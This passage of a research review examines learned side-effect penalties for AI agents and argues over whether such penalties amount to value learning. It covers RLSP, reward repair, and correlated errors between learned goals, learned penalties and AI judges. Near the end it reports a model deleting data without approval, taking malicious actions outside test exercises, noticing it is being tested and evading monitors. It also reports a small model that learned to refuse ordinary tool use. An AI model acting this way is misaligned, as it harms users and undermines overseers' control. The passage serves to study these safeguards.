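Another network learns the features from examples of what can happen in the world. Lindner and colleagues kept this separate from learning the reward because a single state contains too little information for both. A network that learned both at once might reward only the exact state the robot first saw.

They first repeated the gridworld tests, and the robot behaved as it had with the original algorithm, but they used the original hand-written features. A door in these gridworlds is just a location, and nothing in the examples would have led a network to treat it as important. They set the weight on the inferred reward by raising it from zero until the robot's behaviour changed. This worked because they had written each task reward to cause bad behaviour, so they knew the first change was likely to be an improvement, which the designer of a household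 robot wouldn't know.

For comparison, they tested a much simpler rule, which ignores the past and rewards the robot for keeping the features similar to those it first saw. This rule failed to protect the vase because the designers had written the feature to count broken vases. There were none, so the rule gave the feature a weight of zero. Lindner and colleagues think the rule would probably have worked if the feature had counted unbroken vases instead. In the battery test, the rule wrongly led the robot to conserve batteries because it ignored the past.

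The larger tests used simulated bodies, including a running animal called the Cheetah. The researchers took one or more states from an agent that had mastered a skill, and Deep RLSP had to infer the skill from them. Each state included the speed of every joint, so it held more information than a photograph. The scores below are averages over three runs, each starting from a single state.

| Skill | Deep RLSP | Simple rule | Agent trained on the true reward |
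|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Running forwards | 4,591 | 6,466 | 13,236 |
| Running backwards | 5,730 | 12,443 | 13,361 |

The simple rule did better at running, apparently because one state in mid-run is enough to specify the skill. It couldn't reproduce harder skills, such as balancing on the front leg, but Deep RLSP learned them fairly well from a single state. Longer training on the rewards inferred for these harder skills made the behaviour worse, and the balancing Cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found a similar decline with longer training in their insulin task.

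AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) contrasts this with an earlier method that needed 750 human comparisons to teach the Cheetah to run. The newer method saves people that work if a suitable state already exists, as it may in a house where people have lived for years. In these experiments, though, somebody first had to train an agent to produce the state.

The experiments with simulated bodies also test whether an agent can imitate a skill, not whether it leaves things alone. Lindner and colleagues say that Deep RLSP can be used to avoid side effects, but their only evidence for this comes from the small gridworlds. They found it hard to train the networks that guess what happened earlier, and errors built up so quickly that the researchers simulated no more than ten steps into the past. A household robot would need to look back over months of people walking past the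 vase.

### Reading a scene without a fixed past

Both versions of the algorithm assume that Alice has finished what she was doing when the robot observes the state. A robot that arrives while she is decorating might conclude that she likes her furniture piled up in the middle of the room. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) removed this assumption in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*. They also dropped the fixed T, to which they say the original algorithm is "highly sensitive".

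Their method treats the state as a snapshot taken at any point on the way to a goal. For each goal on a list, it samples paths backwards from the snapshot to possible beginnings and forwards to the goal, then calculates how well that goal explains the snapshot. In one test, someone spelling a word with letter blocks had to leave before finishing, and the method inferred the word from the blocks left behind. Ten samples for each goal were enough to produce judgements close to those of 200 human participants, while an earlier method had needed more than 300,000 samples on a simple board.

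The comparison with people shows that the method infers goals from a scene much as a human observer would, such as which gem an agent was walking towards. It doesn't cover how much anyone would mind a broken vase. An algorithm for side effects could treat unfinished work the same way, but it would still have to infer how much people would mind changes to things that were never anybody's goal.

More recent work on household robots combines the state of a room with other evidence. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) presents a test in which a robot puts new objects away in a partly filled room, matching both the existing arrangement and the way the same user arranged things before. The 110,000 examples come from 72 real users, so they reflect people's actual tastes instead of those programmed into Alice. But the robot is learning where people put things, and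 the earlier arrangements are demonstrations, which RLSP did not use.

In *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning*, Kwon, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked a robot to tidy a desk on which somebody had built an elaborate Lego sports car. A language model, with help from a model that interprets images, decided what the robot should look at more closely and whether it should take the car apart. The robot relied on what the language model had learned about people in general, rather than simulating how the car came to be there. That knowledge might also have led it to protect the vase in the far corner, where Alice never walks. But the robot couldn't tell from general knowledge if Alice was tired of the car and wanted the bricks back in their box.

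## The argument that a learned penalty is value learning under another name

Human feedback can range from a single weight to a verdict on every action. But according to two arguments, a penalty can reliably identify the changes people mind only if it contains most of a full account of their values. A designer who learned such a penalty would therefore have done value learning.

### A perfect measure of bad change

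Turner made the first argument in 2018, in his list of properties that an impact measure should have. Suppose a designer has a measure of how much bad change an agent causes, and it is accurate even in strange situations that only a powerful agent would bring about. The designer gives an agent only the task of keeping the score as low as possible. If the measure also shows which way is good, this agent will do what people want. Building the measure would therefore require solving the alignment problem.

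Imagining an agent whose only objective is the penalty is a way to test how much information about human values the penalty contains, though nobody plans to run such an agent.

Evan Hubinger (2019) raised a similar objection in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*. If an impact measure is added to an agent's training objective to make that objective match what people want, the measure has to capture "basically everything you might care about", and he could not see what it would then add. *Total alignment*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia covering AI alignment, likewise describes an AI that knows everything worth knowing about which impacts are bad, and so would not need to be told to keep its impact low. Both remarks concern complete knowledge, so they leave open whether a penalty based on partial knowledge is useful.

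### Whether the measure shows which way is good

Turner's argument depends on this condition, though he put it in brackets. Suppose a house contains two intact vases, three broken ones and some glue. One agent loses 5 points for each vase it breaks. Another has the same penalty but also gains 3 points for each vase it mends. Neither has any other task.

| What the agent does | Penalty only | Penalty and credit |
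|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks one vase | −5 | −5 |
| Mends the three broken vases | 0 | 9 |
| Breaks one vase and mends it | −5 | −2 |

The first agent can't do better than 0, so it has no reason to do anything. The same is true of any agent that only minimises a penalty that is never negative and is zero when the agent does nothing. An idle agent is harmless, but it doesn't solve the alignment problem. The second agent fetches the glue, and it will mend vases that the owner meant to throw away if that improves its score. Because it tries to improve the house, it will act on any mistake in the measure about what counts as an improvement.

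The size of the credit also matters. If breaking a vase loses 5 points and mending one earns 6, the agent would gain a point each time it did both, and would keep doing so forever. If mending earns exactly 5, its score would depend only on the change in the number of intact vases by the end, as it would if someone had stated what an intact vase is worth.

Turner did not work through such cases, but they show that both parts of the restriction are necessary. A penalty that is never negative can still direct an agent if it applies to doing nothing. For example, the designer could penalize the second agent by the number of points it falls short of 9. This penalty is never negative, but doing nothing now carries a penalty of 9, so the agent mends all three vases.

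Turner's argument is also stronger against his own example of a value-laden measure, a neural network that takes two states of the world and scores how bad the change from the first to the second is. Suppose the network gives 5 for the change from an intact vase to a broken one, and 0 for the reverse. If breaking the vase is bad by 5 points, restoring it is presumably good by 5 points. The designer can therefore find out which change is good by swapping the two inputs and subtracting one score from the other, even though the network never outputs a negative number.

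This works only if the network is accurate in both directions and the value of a change depends only on the two states. It doesn't work for a penalty on actions. For example, no action reverses dropping a vase, so the penalty for dropping it has no reverse.

### Which methods credit improvements

The scoring rules are enough to classify most of these methods by what an agent would do if it followed only the learned part, although their designers did not classify them this way.

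| Method | Penalty for doing nothing | Credit for improvements | Agent that followed only this part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed impact measure with an inaction baseline and a fitted λ | No | No | Stays idle |
| Approvals and severity ratings | Only if someone rejects waiting | No | Usually stays idle |
| Corrections and demonstrations | Yes, where the person acted instead | No | Copies the person in those places |
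| Inferred prohibitions | Only if waiting is forbidden | No | Usually stays idle |
| Whitelisting | Only if something else causes a change | No | Stays idle or interferes |
| CoCoRL's limits | Possible | No | Stays within the range of past behaviour |
| RLSP | Possible | Yes | Pursues what it infers the resident wants |
| Reward repair | Possible | Possible | May pursue improvements |

Most of the methods can only discourage actions. Attainable utility preservation takes the absolute value of the change in an agent's ability to reach a goal, so it penalizes improvements as well as reductions. Fitting λ, the weight on the penalty, does not change the penalty's sign or its value when the agent does nothing, so Turner's argument does not apply.

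Corrections are an exception because they may penalize standing still. The penalty is never negative, but an agent that minimized it would do what the person told it to do. CoCoRL can also rule out doing nothing, just as it can rule out staying off the grass.

RLSP assigns positive weights as well as negative ones, which is why its robot picked apples without a task reward. Reward repair can also learn corrections of either sign, although its training at first favours negative ones. Turner's condition can therefore hold for both methods. His argument also requires the learned reward to be right everywhere, which neither method achieved.

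### Any true reward is the written reward plus a correction

The second argument begins with an identity that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues state when they introduce reward repair:

true reward = written reward + correction

Adding a correction equal to the difference between a written reward and the intended one turns the first into the second. An impact penalty is such a correction with its sign reversed. If the penalty can take any form, some version of it will repair any written reward, however much the designer left out.

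Because the written reward is already known, a designer who has the right penalty can subtract it from the written reward to get the true reward, and one who has the true reward can work out the penalty. On this argument, specifying the penalty and specifying the true reward are equally hard, so a designer can't use a penalty to avoid specifying what the written reward left out.

The identity doesn't show how hard the correction is to learn. If the written reward is already right, the correction is zero, and if it is blank, the correction is the entire true reward. A further premise comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* (2016), which claims that an AI would need preferences containing a large amount of data to do the right things without observing humans any further.

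Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program for human values has a million lines and the reward for a shopping trip has ten. If the correction took only a thousand lines, the two together would describe human values in about 1,010 lines, which contradicts the assumption. The correction must therefore have nearly a million lines. Neither Yudkowsky nor Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make this calculation, but their claims together imply that an exact correction to a short reward is almost as long as the values it has to supply. Learning the correction from people doesn't make it shorter, but most of its content then has to come from their answers rather than from a programmer.

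### Inferring a penalty and inferring a reward

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) proved a related result for penalties that an agent learns from demonstrations, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Many such methods fit a cost for each state and action, plus a multiplier λ. If the cost can take any scale, λ is redundant, because a cost of 5 with a λ of 2 gives the same penalty as a cost of 10 with a λ of 1. If the rewards and costs are also weighted sums of the same features, then the task reward minus the cost is another weighted sum of those features. Under these conditions, they show, inferring constraints is "simply an instance" of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards.

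Hugessen and colleagues tested this on five simulated bodies, such as a walker and a swimmer, mostly with limits on where they could go. A modified reward-learning method earned more reward on average before its first violation than a standard method for learning constraints, and it broke the limits less often. The results varied a lot between runs, and the two methods used different algorithms to train the agent, so Hugessen and colleagues don't claim that reward learning is always better.

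Their theorem allows costs of either sign, but for practical use they recommend keeping costs positive, so that a learned constraint "can only discourage the agent from visiting certain states". A penalty that can also reward the agent is harder to tell apart from a goal, much as in Turner's argument.

The difference between a reward and a penalty also depends partly on what the designer holds fixed. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that several combinations of rewards and constraints may explain the same demonstrations. Methods for inferring constraints usually avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the reward is known, which rules out other motives, such as one involving the flower bed.

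*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learned reward correction and a learned cost don't carry over equally well to a new task, as they should if learning a penalty were value learning under another name. The correction can raise or lower the reward for any state and action, while the cost is never negative and the agent must keep it within a limit. The paper's upper bound on the number of samples is higher for the cost by a factor that grows as 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.95, that factor is 400. But a new reward can cancel out the correction. If the correction takes off 5 points for breaking a vase and a new task gives 8 points for the shortcut, the agent breaks the vase. With a limit on the cost, training can raise λ, the weight on the cost, until the agent goes around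 the vase.

A separate cost function can therefore mark the vase as off limits however much reward the task offers, which a correction to a single reward doesn't do. The cost function is still learned from human behaviour, but it captures a narrower judgement than a full account of what people want.

### How many numbers people have to supply

The amount of information people provide varies widely. Suppose twenty yes-or-no facts describe a house, such as whether the vase is intact, and a robot has ten possible actions. The facts allow 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, states. If each learned number can take one of 16 values, people must give four yes-or-no answers to settle each one, since each answer can at best halve the possibilities.

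| What people determine | Numbers to learn | Yes-or-no answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| One weight on the whole penalty | 1 | 4 |
| One cost for each fact | 20 | 80 |
| One penalty for each state and action | 10,485,760 | 41,943,040 |

These figures apply when nobody knows anything about the numbers in advance. The λ on the whole penalty does not add a twenty-first number to the twenty costs, because each cost can be multiplied by λ beforehand. This is why separate penalties of 5, 3 and 1 could reproduce all the householder's answers with λ fixed at 1.

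Some methods fall between the rows of the table. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) allows constraints on states, actions or features, each with its own penalty. For the house, this could mean as many as 1,048,606 penalties. But every constraint in the paper's experiments had the same penalty of 50 points, so the agent did not have to tell serious violations from slight ones.

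A penalty can be made still more general by applying it to whole runs of behaviour instead of to each state and action. Liu and colleagues describe penalties of this kind, which need not be the sum of a penalty for each step. Such a penalty could express the damage to a lawn that becomes bare only on the fiftieth crossing, but there are far more possible runs than states.

No owner will answer 42 million questions, so in practice a model fills in most of the penalties by treating similar situations alike. Somebody or something then has to determine which situations count as similar.

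### What a list of features already says

The designer often decides how much of the penalty is left to learn by choosing the features. In the city that Anand and Saisubramanian simulated, the agent's model distinguished only three kinds of ground, so three answers from a human could determine the whole penalty. The form of the penalty allowed a different number for every state and action, but the features removed nearly all of that freedom.

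The choice of features can contain more information than the penalties people attach to them. Suppose the designer picks the twenty facts about the house from a thousand candidates. There are about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ ways to do this, so identifying one takes at least 138 yes-or-no answers, compared with 80 for the penalties. Some of that information isn't about values, because the designer also leaves out things the robot can't affect. But a designer who includes vases but omits the late husband's bath water has decided that no answer from the owner can protect the water.

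A simple weighted sum also requires the costs to combine by addition. Losing one of two spare keys may not matter, while losing both leaves the owner locked out. Assigning a separate cost to each key cannot capture this, because losing the second is bad only if the first is also lost. The designer can add a feature for "no spare key left", but only if they already know that the combination matters.

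Turner's definition of "value-agnostic" suggests testing for this hidden content by asking whether someone who understood physics but knew nothing about people could have written the list. Such a person could list the positions of objects, but would have no reason to single out vases and could hardly come up with "embarrassing the owner in front of guests". The more the designer used knowledge of people to write the list, the more value learning they have already done by hand.

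Leaving the features to a neural network spares the designer from specifying them, but the network then has to learn from its training examples which differences matter. If those examples never show that people treat two kinds of water differently, the network has no basis for separating them.

### When a correction is simpler than the whole reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the main reply to the second argument, which is that repair may need less data when the correction is less complex than the full reward, and that fixing a few steps of behaviour may be enough. Scobee and Sastry similarly argue that behaviour that would need a complicated reward to explain can often be described more briefly as a simple reward with some constraints.

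This is compatible with the million-line calculation, which was for a correction that is exactly right in every situation. A shopping robot can use a much less complete correction because it will never have to decide whether a change in a patient's serotonin matters.

The correction doesn't have to be exact even for the vase. In the house with the open door, any penalty above 1 point for the broken vase makes the robot close the door. The designer doesn't need to know whether the owner would put the loss at 5 points or 500, as long as the penalty for breaking the vase is at least as large as the reward for any task.

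The correction is simple only if the written reward is also right about most of what the agent does and its mistakes follow a pattern. If the reward is wrong only when something fragile is in the agent's way, one feature may cover every case, but if it has hundreds of unrelated mistakes, the correction has to list them all and may be longer than the true reward.

A penalty can only subtract points, so obtaining the true reward with one also requires a written reward that is at least as high as the true reward at every step. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call such a written reward overly optimistic. Their insulin task fails this condition because its written reward subtracts points for the cost of treatment that the patient needs. A penalty on side effects could not restore those points, but a correction that can also add points could.

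Their theory does not show that a written reward makes learning easier. For one version of the method, they prove an upper bound on the total performance an agent loses while it learns, assuming that the true reward for a run is a weighted sum of known features. When the agent knows how the world responds to its actions, the bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of features and to the square root of the number of rounds. An earlier method that learns the reward from preferences, without a written reward, has the same bound up to constant factors. The evidence for an advantage comes from their experiments, which tested a version that the bound doesn't cover. In those experiments, repairing a written reward mostly needed fewer comparisons than learning one from scratch.

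### What the arguments establish for each kind of penalty

Neither argument succeeds when human feedback sets only a single weight, λ. Fitting λ can't turn a penalty into a goal, and one number can't contain everything that the written reward left out. If the impact measure is value-agnostic, the feedback determines only how much task performance to give up for a given reduction in impact.

Learning a penalty weight for each feature involves a limited amount of value learning. If the weights can only discourage, and doing nothing carries no penalty, they don't give the agent a goal. If some weights are positive, as in RLSP, they can give it one, but only in terms of the features on the list. The second argument therefore applies only to what the list covers. Twenty weights can't fully describe human values, although the designer may have needed to know a good deal about people to choose the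 twenty features.

A learned penalty function comes closest to what both arguments describe. Anand and Saisubramanian define the negative side effects their penalty should prevent as "immediate, undesired, unmodeled effects", and an agent can't tell which effects are undesired without information about people. By the second argument, the function would be about as hard to specify as everything the designer left out if it had to be right everywhere and for every task. By Turner's argument, it could serve as a goal in its own right if it also credited improvements. But the functions researchers have trained cover only a few kinds of damage in small worlds. Learning them is value learning in the ordinary sense, because the agent infers from human data what people mind, but it requires only a small part of a complete account of human values.

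## The argument that a learned penalty fails when the learned goal fails

Turner's 2018 list also included a strategic reason for keeping values out of an impact measure. Designers need the measure most if their attempt to give the agent the right goal fails. A measure that relies on value learning will probably fail in the same situations. Turner allowed that a measure could rely only partly on a rough picture of human preferences, but it would be wrong at least to the extent that the picture was.

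The argument is stronger when people supply more of the penalty. Suppose people's mistakes lead a designer to set λ at 2 when it should be 5. The agent will break a vase to save 3 steps, but not to save 1. If the same mistakes lead a learned penalty function to give the vase no penalty, the agent will break it even to save 1 step.

The argument is also stronger when the goal is learned from people. In most of the methods described so far, the designer writes the task reward by hand and only the penalty comes from human data. The designer might forget the vase, and a householder might give a misleading answer about it, but either mistake can happen without the other. If the goal and the penalty both come from the same householder's answers, one misunderstanding can make both wrong.

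### How often both are wrong

Suppose the goal is wrong whenever it favours a damaging action, and the penalty is wrong whenever it would fail to prevent one. Damage then requires both to be wrong at once. If each is wrong in a proportion p of cases, and the correlation between their errors is ρ (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always coincide), then:

proportion of cases where both are wrong = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

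With p at 10 per cent, this gives:

| Correlation | Both wrong | Goal's errors that the penalty catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | None |

A crude penalty can therefore do better than an accurate one if its errors are independent of the goal's. If the learned goal is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, a fixed impact measure that misses half of all damage, independently of the goal's errors, leaves both the goal and the penalty wrong in 5 per cent of cases. A learned penalty that misses only a tenth of the damage leaves both wrong in 5.5 per cent if the correlation between its errors and the goal's is 0.5.

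Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to AI safety in general. If ten safety techniques each fail one time in ten, they would all fail at once one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if their failures always coincided. Dung and Mai checked seven techniques against seven general conditions that might make them fail, and found that three inexpensive techniques based on feedback from people or other AI systems had nearly all the same weaknesses. They reached this result by argument rather than experiment and call it highly exploratory.

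The percentages also understate the danger from an agent that searches for high scores. Suppose it chooses among ten plans, and the learned goal and the penalty have the same chance of both being wrong about each plan, independently of the other plans. The chance that both are wrong about at least one plan is about 10 per cent if goal and penalty errors are uncorrelated, 43 per cent if their correlation is 0.5 and 65 per cent if they always coincide. The agent is also more likely to choose such a plan than a sound one, because the errors make the plan's score too high. This may partly explain why behaviour sometimes got worse when researchers trained agents for longer on repaired rewards.

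### Errors that more feedback does not remove

A designer can average out people's random errors by collecting more answers, but not their systematic errors, which can affect two sets of answers in the same way.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) demonstrated one such error with a virtual dog. They asked online participants to train the dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. Participants rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50, whose labels ranged from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

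The researchers had in fact programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. For the first two walks, it was "bad" and went straight through the green squares, "alright" and took a needlessly long way round them, or "good" and took the best route. On the third walk every dog behaved like the "alright" one, so all participants rated an identical first step. The average ratings were:

| Behaviour on the first two walks | Average rating of the same step |
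|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People who had watched a bad dog tended to reward the step, while those who had watched an "alright" or "good" dog tended to punish it. The difference between the latter two groups was not statistically significant. Participants seem to have judged the step compared with the dog's earlier behavior rather than on its own merits.

The same habit could distort a goal and a penalty together. Suppose a robot has been smashing vases, then takes a slow route that only scuffs the carpet. A relieved householder might rate its work too highly and also call the scuff harmless. The learned goal would then place too much value on the route, and the penalty for the scuff would be too small. If the householder instead judged damage while watching a second robot that had always been careful, the scuff would look like a lapse, and its penalty might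 be too large. MacGlashan and colleagues collected only one kind of rating, so their experiment doesn't show how often a goal and a penalty would be distorted together.

A designer can allow for people's habit of rating an agent against its current behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm that interprets each rating this way, and used it to teach a real robot five behaviours.

The wording of a question matters too. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people the scoring rules of a delivery game and then asked them to compare pairs of routes. An algorithm that learns from such comparisons has to assume what people are comparing, such as the points earned along each route or the quality of the driver's decisions. These can differ. Buying a lottery ticket, for example, is usually a poor decision even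 if the ticket wins.

Nine people answered each version of the question. The neutral version asked "Which path do you prefer?", the second asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and the third asked which reflected better decision-making. The second and third versions moved people's answers slightly towards the matching assumption, though the change was statistically significant only for immediate outcomes. With both, the learned reward led to near-optimal behaviour more often than with the neutral question. A follow-up experiment, in which tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, gave mixed results, and one question moved answers significantly towards an assumption the researchers had not been aiming for.

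The wording of the question could cause the same error in the goal and the penalty in the example of the house with the open door. If a recording ends when the robot reaches the shop, the vase is still standing. A householder asked about immediate outcomes would choose the run in which the robot left the door open, because it was quicker. If a designer learned both the goal and the penalty from these answers, neither model would account for the vase.

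Some shared errors come from the agent's description of the world rather than from people. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) points out that methods for learning about side effects usually assume that this description contains every feature the agent needs, when it may contain only those relevant to the task. A missing feature, such as the type of floor in the box-pushing task, would affect both a learned goal and a learned penalty, even if different people trained them.

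### Shared errors among AI judges

AI judges are language models that decide which of two answers is better, and developers often use their decisions in place of human feedback. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared judges' decisions with trusted labels and calculated how strongly the judges' errors were correlated. One of their datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, contains pairs of answers for research on safety training. The last column below applies the formula to the correlations they found on 300 of these pairs.

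| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Both wrong, if each erred in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models, each with two styles of prompt | 63% | 0.27 | 3.4% |
| Three Gemini models | 65% | 0.32 | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 71% | 0.60 | 6.4% |

The GPT, Claude and Grok judges come from three different companies, yet their errors were the most strongly correlated. On another dataset, where each was right more than 90 per cent of the time, they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. This overlap was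 greater among more accurate models, even those from different companies.

Neither study compared a learned reward with a learned cost, so the table is only a rough guide to how often the two would fail together. The judges all answered the same question, whereas a reward model and a cost model answer different ones, so the two models' errors might be more independent than the judges' were. But reward and cost models often start from the same language model and learn from the same people's labels, so they may have more in common than judges from rival companies.

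### Separate data for the goal and the penalty

One reply to Turner is to learn the goal and the penalty from different data. Safe RLHF does this for language models. It learns a reward from labels about which answers are more helpful and a cost from labels about which are more harmful (*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, 2026). It keeps the measured cost within a limit during training.

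This works as a safeguard only if whatever misleads people about helpfulness doesn't also mislead them about harm. Separate labels don't guarantee that, because a rater who doesn't realise that some medical advice is dangerous may call it both helpful and harmless.

Separate labels can produce separate errors, though. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticizes Safe RLHF's cost model for learning from comparisons, because it then has to give one answer a higher cost even when both are harmless. That model scored two safe answers 0.80 and 0.70, which counted as unsafe, while Certifiable Safe RLHF's own model scored them 0.05 and 0.35. These examples come from a rival method, but they show a mistake that makes the agent less useful without making it more dangerous.

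Using a different model for each job is another way to separate the errors, but changing the supplier may not be enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of judge. Possible causes include judges reading instructions too literally, unwritten conventions and disagreement among the human raters, but the data could not distinguish between them.

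A weaker model may be a more independent check. Hossain and colleagues found that leading commercial models' errors had an average correlation of 0.44 with one another, but only 0.07 with those of smaller open-weight models. Their averages imply that two leading models would both be wrong on about 5.5 per cent of the pairs, compared with about 4.8 per cent for a leading model and a small one, even though the small models were wrong a third of the time. A penalty that was wrong that often would also raise many false alarms.

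Varying the question could also help. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting several sets of preferences that match different assumptions, because each contains information that the others lack. They leave this to future work, and they propose it as a way to learn a better reward rather than a separate penalty. Safe RLHF shows that developers can train a reward and a cost on separate labels. To find out whether separate labels make the two models fail independently, someone would have to check both against trusted labels for the same cases.

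### Letting doubt count against acting

A second reply is to accept that the penalty will contain errors, but try to make them reduce the agent's usefulness before they reduce its safety. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the householder would put the loss of a vase at 0, 5 or 10 points, and a shortcut through the vase would save 7 steps, each worth a point. An agent that uses the average penalty of 5 breaks the vase, while one that uses the highest plausible penalty of 10 walks round it. If the vase turns out to be worthless, the cautious agent has wasted 7 steps.

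*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a strict version from 2018 by Zhang, Durfee and Singh. The agent first treats every feature it is unsure about as "locked" and looks for a way to do its task without changing any of them. If it can't find one, it asks a person which features it may change and plans again. If side effects are still unavoidable, it stops. This version covers side effects that are certain, irreversible and avoidable.

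Leike and colleagues mention a gentler version from 2017, in which the agent infers the reward the designer probably meant and avoids risks where the written reward is ambiguous. They report promising results on toy problems.

Both versions assume that the agent is unsure in the cases where it is wrong. This tends to be true of random errors, because inconsistent answers leave the agent in doubt, but not of systematic ones. If every householder who has watched a clumsy robot calls a scuffed carpet harmless, their agreement makes the agent more confident in the mistake.

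The same problem arises if a designer trains several penalty models and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that combining evaluators cannot by itself correct errors that they all share. Hossain and colleagues calculate that even a unanimous verdict from their ten open-weight judges provides only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would, so an agent that treated the ten votes as independent would be much too confident.

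Caution can also spread further than a designer intends. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, trained small language models to use software tools, partly on examples from public datasets. Some of those examples showed an assistant declining to act, and one model learned from them to avoid using tools in general. Its accuracy on one part of a standard test fell from 88.0 to 31.4 per cent, then recovered to 84.8 per cent when the researchers filtered out the refusals. They would have missed the fault without an outside test, because the model had performed almost perfectly on tasks like those in their own training set.

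### How trained limits have held up

Kovalenko and Redchych also tested whether a model can learn to ask before doing something irreversible. In their simulated office, each tool comes with a declaration of what it does. A "destructive" tool deletes data, reaches other people or moves money, and the model is supposed to propose using it and wait for confirmation. Before training, one model deleted something or sent a message without confirmation 94 times in a single set of test tasks.

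Training taught the models to ask before using familiar tools, but they asked much less often before using tools they had not seen. The models did not read the declarations, so they had apparently learned to associate confirmation with particular tool names. Adding the declarations to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on limits trained into a much larger model. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its staff's use of its coding agent and simulated what Astra would do next. A monitor flagged 34 actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures include only what the monitor caught. Astra's written reasoning also mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6 per cent of the runs, compared with 2.8 per cent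 for Sol. When OpenAI excluded runs in which either model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer flags than Sol.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra under more pressure, in difficult simulated cybersecurity exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. In some of these runs, it tried to slip harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs. The institute doesn't know how much Astra's suspicion that the setting was simulated affected its behaviour.

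Astra often asked for permission (81 per cent), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27 per cent). The model evidently kept to stated limits much better than to limits it had to infer. In each of the 60 runs, the model's pursuit of its task led to a harmful action and its trained restraint failed to prevent it. But the figures don't include how often that restraint succeeded, so we can't use them to work out how strongly the two kinds of failure are correlated.

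In an account of its preparations for Astra, OpenAI describes safeguards that detect and contain harmful actions as a second layer of defence, in addition to training. This layer can help even if the model's goal and its learned restraint fail together, as long as it doesn't fail in the same cases. The system card gives some reason to worry that it might, because Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers told it to.

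### A fixed penalty as a floor

A third reply is to keep a value-agnostic penalty and let feedback only adjust it. In the strictest form, feedback can raise the penalty but never lower it:

penalty = the larger of (λ × fixed impact) and the learned penalty

Suppose the fixed measure counts each irreversible change as 1, and λ is 3. If feedback correctly sets the penalty for breaking the vase at 5, the agent uses 5. If a systematic error sets it at 0, the agent still uses 3, and walks round the vase unless that takes more than 3 extra steps. But dirty water, which the householder doesn't mind losing, also carries a penalty of 3. A designer could let feedback reduce the fixed penalty by up to half, which would lower the water's penalty to 1.5, but a mistake could then lower the vase's penalty to 1.5 too.

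A fixed measure can help as a floor even if it is unreliable. Suppose a learned goal and a learned penalty are both wrong at the same time in 5.5 per cent of cases, and the fixed measure misses 30 per cent of damage. If its misses are independent of the other errors, all three are wrong in 1.65 per cent of cases. The floor could catch cases like the vase that Alice never walked past, which relative reachability protected and RLSP did not.

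This reply assumes that the fixed measure's errors are independent. A householder's mistakes can't affect the measure, because it is value-agnostic, but it may share other weaknesses with the learned parts. If all three use the same description of the world, and that description contains no vases, all three will miss the broken vase. They may also rely on the same faulty predictions of what an action will do.

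With three components, a designer also has to count how often all three fail together, not just measure how each pair of errors is correlated. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a proof by Chen (2026) that correlations between pairs cannot determine how often a whole group is wrong. If three components are each wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and no two of them have correlated errors, all three can fail together in anywhere from zero to 1 per cent of cases.

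In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues suggested combining a penalty such as relative reachability with human oversight, mainly so that people would need to supply less information, but they did not test the combination. Two years later, Krakovna and colleagues still thought it unclear how well an agent could learn to avoid side effects from human oversight. To test whether a fixed penalty limits damage when the feedback is wrong, researchers would need to give an agent systematically wrong feedback and compare the damage it did with and without the penalty.

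## The argument that some knowledge of values is needed and a little is enough

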